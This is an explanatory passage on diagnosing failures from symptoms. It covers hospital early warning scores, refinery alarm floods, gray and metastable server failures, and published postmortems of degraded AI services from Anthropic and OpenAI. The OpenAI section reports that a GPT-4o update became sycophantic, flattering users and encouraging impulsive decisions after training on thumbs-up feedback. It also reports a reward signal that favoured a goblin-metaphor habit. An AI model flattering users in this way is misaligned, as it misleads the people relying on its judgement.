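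In the toothbrushing case, the monitor estimated breathing from the same electrodes, so the arm movement distorted that signal too, and the screen showed 162 breaths a minute. This second abnormal reading therefore did not independently confirm the first. The patient's arterial pressure, measured by a different sensor, continued to rise and fall at a normal pace.

The study also tested the popular explanation that false alarms come from poor contact between electrodes and skin. Only about 9% of the false alarms had a poor signal, so changing the electrodes every day would do little about most of them. Software that reads all the leads seems more promising, but Drew and colleagues proposed it without testing it. Their nurses also had the recordings, the patients' charts and plenty of time, and the software may not have all of these.

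### Adding up small abnormalities

Outside intensive care, nurses usually measure vital signs every few hours. Many hospitals combine the results into an early warning score, which adds up points for how far each sign is from normal. In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians in London published a standard version, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). Six of its seven parts can score up to 3 points each, and the seventh, the use of extra oxygen, scores 2.

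Here are two invented patients, scored with the 2012 rules.

| Reading | First patient | Points | Second patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 | 37.0°C | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 125 | 0 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
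| **Total** | | **5** | | **3** |

The first patient has four mildly abnormal signs and the second has one very abnormal sign. Under the College's guidance, a nurse should call a doctor for both, because a total of 5 or more, or 3 points for any single sign, is enough for a call. The clinicians who designed the score agreed on the single-sign rule by consensus rather than deriving it from data.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, tested that condition on 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, England. They checked whether death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care followed within 24 hours of each set. Sicker patients have their signs taken more often, so they drew one set at random from each stay, calculated the risks, and repeated this 10,000 times.

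Patients like the second one, whose total of 3 came from a single sign, had about a quarter of the odds of dying within a day compared with patients whose total was 5. Patients whose total of 4 included a sign scoring 3 had about half the odds of those with a total of 5. A total of 4 made up entirely of smaller abnormalities seemed more dangerous than a total of 3 from a single sign, though the difference could have been chance.

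If nurses had called a doctor only for totals of 5 or more, they would have made 220 calls a day and caught 2.99 patients a day who went on to have one of the three outcomes. Adding the single-sign rule would have raised these daily figures to 307 calls and 3.08 patients. The hospital would have caught about one more patient every 11 days, with nearly 1,000 extra calls over that time.

Among patients with the same total, those with a sign scoring 3 were at somewhat higher risk in these data, but the difference was not statistically significant. The exception was a temperature of 35°C or below, which indicated a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest setting more extreme limits at which one sign would be enough for a call. This agrees with the theory, in which a single reading can be decisive if it is rare enough among healthy patients.

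The comparison may somewhat understate the danger of a single extreme sign. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and a breathing rate of 26 is more likely to worry a nurse than four small deviations. If doctors treated those patients early, fewer of them would have died. A single clear problem is also easier to treat. The data came from one hospital. Several of the researchers had helped develop the score on which NEWS is based, and some had a financial interest in the software that collected the readings.

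### The same signs combined in two ways

Some hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, call an emergency team when any one of several vital signs passes an extreme limit, such as a pulse below 40 or above 120, instead of using a score. *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2016) applied 44 sets of such limits to 2,245,778 sets of vital signs from a later period at the same Portsmouth hospital.

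The area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve measures how well NEWS separates patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reading taken within 24 hours before a bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen reading not followed by such an outcome. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. NEWS reached 0.91 for death, 0.86 for unplanned intensive care, 0.78 for cardiac arrest and 0.88 for the three together.

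A set of extreme limits either triggers a call or doesn't, so it gives a single point rather than a curve. Smith and colleagues plotted each of the 44 sets by how many bad outcomes it would catch and how many false calls it would cause. Every point lay on the worse side of the NEWS curve, so a hospital using any of these sets could have chosen a NEWS threshold with a better balance between outcomes caught and false calls.

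A hospital that compares only standard thresholds could easily reach the opposite conclusion. At a total of 7, where the College recommends calling an emergency team, NEWS flagged 44.5% of the readings that came before a bad outcome, while some sets of extreme limits flagged up to 71.2%. But those sets also led to far more calls, and a lower NEWS threshold would have caught more patients too.

Both methods use several vital signs but combine them differently. Using extreme limits detects only whether any sign is very abnormal. The score also counts mild changes, which matter when an illness causes small changes in breathing, pulse and temperature together. Adding points is still crude, because it treats a fast pulse and a fever as separate evidence, though a fever often speeds up the pulse.

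Forster, McKeever and colleagues in Nottingham found a similar pattern among patients with lung disease at another group of hospitals. Their paper, *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions Using Patterns of National Early Warning Scores*, used NEWS2, a revised version of the score. Of the readings taken within a day of a patient's death, 87% had a total of 5 or more. Adding the single-sign rule raised this to 89%, but the share of other readings that correctly led to no call fell from 72% to 67%. Staff would have had to respond to 38 readings, instead of 32, for each one that preceded a death.

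### Earlier scores and a different normal

Forster and colleagues also tested whether the recent history of a patient's score improves the prediction. They added the highest score from the preceding 24 hours to the latest one. The area under the curve rose from 0.888 to 0.902, and by a similar amount in a second group of patients admitted later. In that group, a threshold of 12 on the combined score gave 9.2% fewer calls than a threshold of 5 on the latest score, without missing more deaths.

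However, the combined score doesn't account for whether a patient is getting better or worse. A patient who has improved from 8 this morning to 5 has a combined score of 13 and passes the threshold, while one who has just worsened to 5 after scoring no more than 2 all day does not. The rule works on average because patients who were recently very ill often relapse, but a doctor would still want to know about the second patient. A rule that also used the direction of change might catch both.

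Normal readings also differ between people. Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, often live with low blood oxygen. At a threshold of 5, the score flagged 77% of readings before a death in this group, compared with 87% for all lung patients. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for people whose illness makes too much oxygen dangerous.

This correction has not clearly helped, though it seems sensible. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* covers 251,266 admissions at five British hospitals, including 48,898 patients whose records put them at risk of this type of breathing failure. In that group, the area under the curve for death within 24 hours was 0.860 for NEWS2 and 0.881 for the older version. A new baseline can make a score worse if it fits the patients badly, so it needs testing like any other change.

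### The case for a single sign

For more than 20 years, nurses at a hospital near Chicago have called the intensive care team as soon as they see any one of 14 warning signs, rather than waiting for a combined score to reach a threshold. A nurse and a doctor reach the bedside within ten minutes. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) examined 182 of these calls in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system*. Only 10 of the patients had a National Early Warning Score (NEWS) total of 7 or more at the time, yet 122 moved to a higher level of care, 58 of them to intensive care.

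These figures are weaker evidence against the score than they appear. The researchers counted NEWS points only for the signs that had prompted the call, so a patient with several other mild abnormalities got no points for those. The study also had no comparison group, and transfer to intensive care is a poor independent check on whether the call was necessary, because the team itself decided who was transferred.

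The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per 1,000. Gazmuri and colleagues compare this with 1.4 to 11.8 per 1,000 at other hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. With only three events, the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000, which overlaps the low end of that range. A fast response by an experienced team could explain a low rate, whatever sign prompted the call.

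The study rightly points out that almost half of the warning signs behind these calls had no equivalent in NEWS, including the second most common, a nurse's concern about the patient. A nurse may notice that someone looks grey or is struggling to breathe before the measured signs change much. NEWS users may also call for help on these grounds, so hospitals need not choose between the two.

Better prediction may also fail to save lives, because a warning helps only if someone comes to the patient, finds the cause and can treat it. A 2021 systematic review cited by Gazmuri and colleagues found that early warning systems and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

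The score does not help much with finding the cause. Pneumonia and a bleeding ulcer can both speed up a patient's pulse and lower the blood pressure, so either might produce a total of 5, but they need different treatment. The Portsmouth and Nottingham studies therefore support combining several readings to detect that something is wrong, which is easier than diagnosing the cause. None of them tested whether doctors given the full set of readings found the right illness more often than doctors given a single sign.

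### Milford Haven and alarm floods

A process plant has many more sensors than a patient, and one fault can disturb hundreds of them. On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that a control valve was shut when the control system indicated that it was open. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed a valve was shut when it was open.

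According to the Health and Safety Executive, the control screens gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response to the emergency less effective. Each problem makes the other worse. An operator can tell that a vessel is filling up behind a blocked outlet by comparing the flow in with the flow out. But when each part of the plant has a separate screen, the operator has to remember one number while looking for the other, and new alarms keep interrupting. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, which they could have decided to do without knowing which valve was at fault.

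Software can help by comparing a new alarm flood with earlier floods whose causes engineers have already worked out. One simple measure of similarity is the number of alarms that two floods share, divided by the number of different alarms in both together. Suppose a plant has records of two earlier floods:

- **A blocked outlet valve** set off alarms for high level, low outflow, high pressure and an open relief valve.
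- **A cooling failure** set off alarms for high temperature, high pressure and an open relief valve.

A new flood has alarms for high level, low outflow, high pressure and an overheating pump. The new flood and the first record share three of the five distinct alarms that appear in either, so their similarity is 0.6. The new flood and the second record share one of six, which gives 0.17. The software would therefore suggest a blocked outlet. This is the codebook approach with rows taken from past events instead of predictions.

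The order of alarms can distinguish alarm floods that contain the same alarms. A blocked outlet raises the level first and the pressure later, whereas a cooling failure may raise the pressure while the level is still normal. But the same fault doesn't always produce the same order. Two alarms a second apart may swap places next time, and an operator who opens a bypass changes the alarms that follow. A program that requires exactly the same order will miss many true matches, so it has to tolerate small differences.

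Even an unfamiliar fault has a nearest record, as in a codebook, so the software needs a minimum similarity below which it reports no match. In this example, it would accept the diagnosis of a blocked outlet with a minimum of 0.5 but reject it with a minimum of 0.7, even if the outlet really was blocked and the pump had overheated as a result. A higher minimum therefore helps prevent wrong diagnoses, but the software gives no diagnosis more often.

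A fair test of such a program requires alarm floods from faults it has never seen. If engineers test it only on new examples of familiar faults, it can score well and still give confident wrong answers when a new fault occurs. An operator also needs a diagnosis after the first few alarms, although one based on the complete flood is useful for a report the next day. The worst accidents may have no close match in the records, because the same severe accident seldom happens twice at one plant.

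### Gray failure

Large online services run on many servers, and a monitoring program regularly sends each one a simple request to check that it is working. A server can pass this check while users see errors, for example if the check needs only the processor but users' requests need a damaged disk. Huang and colleagues (2017) call this a gray failure.

Suppose one of a service's 100 servers fails 30% of its real requests. If each user's request goes to a random server, only 0.3% of all requests fail. An alarm with a 1% limit does not go off, and the service keeps sending work to the bad server because that server has passed its check.

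Now suppose that each request needs answers from 20 different servers, as a search through a large index might. A fifth of the requests then involve the bad server, and 6% of all requests fail. The same fault now does 20 times as much harm to users. It also looks less like a problem with one machine, because every failed request involved 20 of them.

Engineers can find the faulty server by comparing failed requests with successful ones. If nothing else is wrong, the faulty server took part in every failed request but in only about 15% of the successful ones. Each of the other servers took part in roughly a fifth of each group. The service's average error rate hides this difference, so the logs must record which servers handled each request.

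A mismatch between a server's health check and what its users report is itself a symptom. If the check fails and users also report trouble, the server may simply be down. If users report trouble but the check passes, the cause is probably something the check does not test, such as the disk or the network path from the users to the server.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Some failures continue after the event that started them has ended. Bronson and colleagues (2021) call this a metastable failure. A feedback loop keeps the service down, and retries can easily create one.

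Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and its users send 700. If an answer takes longer than two seconds, the user's app sends the request again, up to three times, so one request can become four.

1. A backup job starts and halves the servers' capacity for a minute. They can process only 500 requests a second, so a queue builds up.
2. The wait soon passes two seconds. The apps give up and send their requests again, and before long 2,800 attempts a second are arriving (700 × 4).
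3. The backup ends and capacity returns to 1,000. But the servers are now working through a queue of old attempts, and by the time they answer one, the app has stopped waiting for it.
4. Almost every answer is too late, so almost every request still produces four attempts. The queue keeps growing.

This service easily handled 700 user requests a second before the backup. Afterwards, it cannot recover until users send fewer than 250 a second (250 × 4 = 1,000), even though nothing in it is broken in the ordinary sense. The backup triggered the failure, but the underlying fault is the combination of generous retries and servers that keep answering requests nobody is waiting for.

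Either part of that combination would be harmless alone. If engineers switch off the retries, the load falls to 700 requests a second, and the servers can use their remaining capacity of 300 a second to clear the queue. If the servers instead refuse any attempt they cannot answer in time, they can give 1,000 useful answers a second. That exceeds the 700 new requests arriving each second, so the service recovers even with retries on.

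A team that looks only for the trigger can wrongly rule out the backup in two ways. Stopping the backup early would not help once the loop has formed, so an engineer who tries it may decide that the backup had nothing to do with the outage. Rerunning the backup at night would cause no trouble either, because half the capacity is enough for the 400 requests a second that users send then. Undoing a recent change is a good test for many faults, but its result means little if the failure can sustain itself.

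### What a user-facing alert leaves open

Google's advice to alert on failures that users see suits both kinds of problem, because an internal health check may miss the gray failure. But an alert set to trigger when 1% of requests fail would miss the gray failure in which only 0.3% failed, even though some users might be badly affected. In the retry example, the alert would trigger only after requests had begun to fail, when the loop might already have formed. A separate warning about shrinking spare capacity could come earlier, like Ewaschuk's exception for a disk that is about to fill up.

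The alert also looks much the same whatever the cause, so distinguishing the two examples from an ordinary surge of visitors requires other readings.

| Reading | Surge of visitors | Gray failure on one server | Retry loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | Up | Up | Up |
| New requests from users | Well above normal | Normal | Normal |
| Attempts per new request | May rise | Slightly up | Close to four |
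| Failures linked to one server | No | Yes | No |

The number of new requests distinguishes a surge from a retry loop, but many services do not record it separately from retries. If a service counts every attempt as a request, a retry loop looks exactly like a surge, and the team may respond by adding servers. That would work here if they could nearly triple capacity quickly, but it would leave the fault in place for the next trigger.

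During an outage, engineers rightly try to restore the service before they explain the failure. Restarting all the servers may empty the queue and end a retry loop, but it can also erase the evidence of the loop. The records may then show only that a backup started, the service failed and a restart fixed it, which makes the backup look like the whole cause. Companies also choose which outages to describe in public, and nobody tests whether a second team with fewer readings from the same outage would reach the same diagnosis. A published account is therefore most convincing when the engineers later reproduced the fault, or removed it and saw the symptoms stop.

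## Published investigations of degraded AI services

When an AI service gets worse, outsiders can compare answers and count complaints, but only the company that runs it can see the routing records, code changes and server settings. A few companies have published postmortems based on these records. Two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI give enough detail to show what the engineers first suspected and how they told one cause from another.

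### Three faults in one summer

Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. According to Willison, the company at first publicly blamed a single fault, a botched upgrade in its serving layer that it said had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours from 25 August. It then found that the same fault had affected Opus 4.

This explanation was correct but incomplete, because a fault that began on 25 August could not have caused the complaints from early August. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic announced two more bugs on 9 September, one of which had been degrading some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 since 5 August. On 12 September Anthropic added another model, Opus 3, to its incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025). It published the full postmortem on 17 September.

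| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Reached users through Amazon or Google | Yes, but rarely | No | No |
| Distinctive symptom | None | Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | None |
| Anthropic's first fix or rollback | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September |

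Sonnet 4 appears in every column, so a complaint about it in late August could have come from any of the three faults. Haiku 3.5 appears in only one, which makes its symptoms much easier to interpret, and the engineers first observed the compiler bug in that model.

The routing error sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers unintentionally increased that share when they made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

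Complaints jumped on the day of the load-balancing change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two because the change was so ordinary. The timing was a useful clue to what triggered the increase, but not to the underlying fault. Reversing only that change would probably have returned complaints to their earlier level while leaving the routing error in place.

Routing was also "sticky": if one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests would probably go there too. Suppose that 16% of requests go to wrong servers and each user sends 20. If the router chose a server afresh each time, 97% of users would get at least one answer from a wrong server, usually among many good ones. If routing were perfectly sticky, 16% of users would get all their answers from wrong servers and the rest would get none. Accurate reports from two people using the same model on the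 same afternoon could therefore conflict.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A defect in the model's weights would have affected every platform, so this difference suggests a fault in the serving layer or the routing.

The corrupted output was easier to trace. A configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. No plausible routing error or prompt change would cause this in a few random requests. The engineers rolled back the faulty configuration eight days after it went live and added a test for unexpected characters to the release process.

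### A repair that exposed an older defect

The compiler bug had a longer history, which began with a different problem.

1. Claude's chips calculated the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out of consideration.
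2. In December 2024 engineers noticed this at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose the most probable token. They added a workaround.
3. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the disagreement. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they took the workaround out.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second defect, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

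In this case, a sensible repair triggered a fault that had been in the system for months without visible harm. An engineer who checked only whether the new code was correct could have approved it and missed the problem.

The same prompt could also work once and fail the next time. The bug's behaviour changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that showed the method failing on the affected type of chip and giving correct results on an ordinary processor. This was far better evidence than complaints because it isolated the suspected method.

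The company had less evidence of the third fault in the other models. It rolled back the change on Opus 3 because users' reports were compatible with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, but rolled back the change there too. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means nobody knows whether Sonnet 4 had the fault. The company then switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

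### Why the evaluations missed the damage

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong token in a program may correct the error a few lines later, so the final answer still passes the test even though the user sees a slower and odder conversation.

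Rare faults have little effect on averages. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouting a question lowers the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves it by almost two points. Even if 16% are misrouted, the score falls by only 3.2 points. A test that sent every question to a wrong server would show the full 20-point drop, but someone would have to suspect the servers before running it.

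Anthropic's plans suggest that its evaluations may also have missed the load balancing error because they bypassed the public routing. An evaluation that does so cannot detect a routing fault, however many questions it has. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use, to catch such errors. It also developed evaluations that could more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones.

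Privacy controls slowed the search. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could see complaints rising but not the conversations that prompted them, which they needed to reproduce the faults. The conversations they could read came from people who had sent feedback, who may not resemble other users.

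The date, model, platform and server type would have been enough to reveal the routing error, and a company can record these without anyone reading the conversations. A program can also search answers for foreign characters and report only the count. Engineers probably do need examples for a vaguer symptom, such as reasoning that seems shallow. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and it asked users to send more reports.

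### One decline with three causes

The three changes that degraded Claude Code in spring 2026 had different causes, although users experienced them as one decline. The first was a deliberate compromise. Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disliked the result, but most left the setting alone even after the company made it more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

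The caching bug is the best example of one fault causing two symptoms that seem unrelated. A conversation with Claude Code can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and processing all of them again for every message would be expensive. Anthropic therefore keeps a processed copy, called a cache. The cache expires after an hour of inactivity, and the whole conversation must then be processed again. Anthropic decided to delete Claude's older reasoning before this reprocessing, to make the conversation shorter and cheaper to resume.

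The program was supposed to delete the earlier reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn of the session. Claude continued working but increasingly had no record of why it had made its previous choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy and had to be processed again. Anthropic believes this is why users reported that their usage limits were draining faster than expected.

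However, VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) describes two changes from the same month that could also explain why users reached their limits sooner. On 6 March, Anthropic shortened the life of some caches from an hour to five minutes. On 26 March, the day the bug went live, it announced that people on its individual plans would move through their five-hour limits faster at busy times. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before.

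| Possible cause | Began | When limits should drain faster | Forgetfulness as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter life of some caches | 6 March | After pauses of more than five minutes | No |
| Peak-hour rule | 26 March | Weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time | No |
| Caching bug | 26 March | For the rest of a session, after an idle hour | Yes |

A user who knew only that their limits were running out faster could not have told which of these was the cause. A user whose limits ran out faster in the evening, in a session that had sat idle over dinner and whose responses then no longer reflected earlier parts of the conversation, would have had good reason to suspect the third. Anthropic's explanation of the faster draining is plausible, but it has not published how much each change contributed.

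### Two experiments that hid the bug

The engineers could not reproduce the caching bug at first because two changes unrelated to the deletion of old reasoning interfered. One was an internal Anthropic experiment with how its servers queued messages. The other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

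The staff therefore learned almost nothing from their normal results, because the broken program looked the same on their machines as a working one. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a tester working quickly through a list of checks would seldom produce. It had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

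Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and all the relevant code repositories. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is mildly encouraging for automated review, but the company already knew which change was at fault and did not report how many false warnings the newer model would raise on harmless code.

The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and normally to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, the engineers ran broader evaluations on versions of the prompt with individual lines removed, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

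A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance. The drop on both models makes this less likely, though Anthropic did not publish the number of questions or the margin of error. Ablation can also miss faults. If two lines each make the model too brief, removing either one may change nothing because the other remains. The result of removing a single line also depends on what else the prompt contains, since this instruction did its damage in combination with other changes.

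### The first explanation in 2026

Before the postmortem, Anthropic's staff had given a simpler account. In early April Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. It showed Claude reasoning less, reading less of the code before editing it, and giving up early more often. Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and repeated his reply on Hacker News under the username bcherny.

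He pointed to the lower default effort and to a switch on 9 February to "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how long it reasons. He also said that one apparent symptom came from the measurement. Claude Code had stopped displaying its reasoning, so the saved session files no longer contained it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less. Laurenzo's counts of reading and editing did not depend on this text, so they were harder to dismiss.

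Cherny's account included one of the three causes in the later postmortem. The caching bug was live when he wrote, but nobody at Anthropic had confirmed it. A reader of the thread replied that Claude was rushing to finish its work even at high effort, which a lower default effort level could not explain. Cherny asked for the IDs of such sessions so the team could examine them, and another user supplied several. This was a good approach because he sought evidence about the remaining symptom even though he already had an explanation for most of the complaints.

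Part of the decline seems to have started too early to be explained by the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Laurenzo's analysis estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, but the first of the changes came in March. The switch to adaptive thinking and the missing text could each explain the earlier fall, but Anthropic left both out of the postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes, and they do match in kind, though not entirely in timing.

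### Good scores and a bad feeling

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's measurements had indicated that the update was an improvement, but the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

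OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed the model's use of memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

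The company's evaluations before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with other people's, the group seemed to like it. However, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". None named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users responded favourably to it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks this was a natural mistake for people who improve models by raising scores. He estimates that such a release involves hundreds of measurements, which can easily seem complete. A few people had misgivings about the update but could not quite describe them.

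The measurements were weaker evidence than their number suggested because none of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked sycophancy. A sycophantic model could do as well on them as a balanced one. Good results in mathematics and coding had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so more of them would not have helped show whether the model was sycophantic.

A subtler weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, the same kind of feedback used in part to train the update. If users approve of flattery, training on their feedback will encourage it, and the flattery will then raise the model's test scores. The test therefore shared the training signal's error. The expert testers provided the only independent evidence about flattery, and their reports were vague.

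An expert tester's vague warning is better treated as a reason for another test than as a reason to always override the numbers. Testers probably feel that something is off about many models that turn out to be fine, though OpenAI did not say how often. In this case, OpenAI could have shown the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and counted how often each approved of them before deciding whether to release the new one.

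Afterwards, OpenAI decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

### Fast recovery and good diagnosis

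The three investigations succeeded at different things.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | Vague complaints | Vague complaints | Testers' unease before release |
| First public explanation | One fault in one model | A lower effort setting | Too much weight on short-term feedback |
| What separated the causes | Dates, models, platforms and a short test program | Tracing the cache and removing lines of the prompt | No published test of the separate changes |
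| Time from first change to last rollback | More than five weeks | Almost seven weeks | About five days |

OpenAI recovered fastest but published the weakest diagnosis. It recovered quickly because it had changed one model for nearly everyone over two days, the flattery was easy to recognise, and it still had the old version. Restoring that version showed that the fault was in the update, but not which part was responsible, and OpenAI called its account of the reward signals an early assessment. To test that account, the company could have trained a version without the thumbs-up signal and measured whether the flattery disappeared.

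Anthropic's faults started on different days and affected different users, so the company had no single earlier version to restore. Its engineers had to separate the causes before they could remove them all, which took longer but produced better evidence. In both of Anthropic's cases, the first explanation was true but accounted for only some of the complaints, which made it easy to stop investigating too soon. The engineers made progress when they took the remaining complaints seriously. Checking whether several faults together explained the symptoms would have suited both cases better than looking for the single closest match.

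None of the three cases cleanly tests whether a pattern of symptoms works better than a single one. In 2025 one very distinctive symptom, the foreign characters, led the engineers to a fault that they fixed before the other two. A large set of mixed symptoms was confusing until someone sorted them by model, date and platform.

### A symptom concentrated in one place

*Where the goblins came from* (2026), a later postmortem by OpenAI, shows how helpful such a division can be. OpenAI's models had a harmless but persistent habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for where it was most common.

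At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy". This personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it. OpenAI used the difference to reject the rival explanation that the model was repeating an internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly.

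The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the mentions of goblins but not their increase from one model to the next. The engineers compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Mentions of creatures also grew during training at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it.

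GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples already contained many mentions of these creatures. The failure continued after its trigger was gone, as can happen with a retry loop. Someone who tested the diagnosis by removing the personality would have seen the symptom return and might have rejected the correct explanation.

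### An investigation that found no main cause

Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, began complaining around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although the company's own use and its main product statistics showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that an OpenAI team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time. The team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

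The team first added a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. They moved all OpenAI staff to the version that customers used. They also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) because each one was another possible difference between two users.

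The engineers then ruled out several possible causes. Evaluations showed no harm from web search or from two months of changes to the prompt. The engineers also found that the system had begun adding two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, but concluded that these did not affect the model's performance. Reporting this finding was useful because an unexplained change near the time of a failure can be mistaken for its cause.

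Several small problems remained. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. When a conversation became too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and performance fell with each summary in a session. More sessions were using summaries, so average results could get worse while every part worked as designed.

OpenAI traced one bug, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, to the code that forces answers into a required format. The symptom closely resembles the Thai and Chinese characters described in Anthropic's postmortem, which a configuration error had caused. The wrong language is therefore a good sign of a problem in token selection, but it doesn't identify the specific fault.

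OpenAI's team also missed a bug that had reached users on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. An outside programmer, johnzfitch, described it in January 2026 in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure deleted certain settings before the main program started, so other programs that Codex ran could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones without warning. In his test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71.

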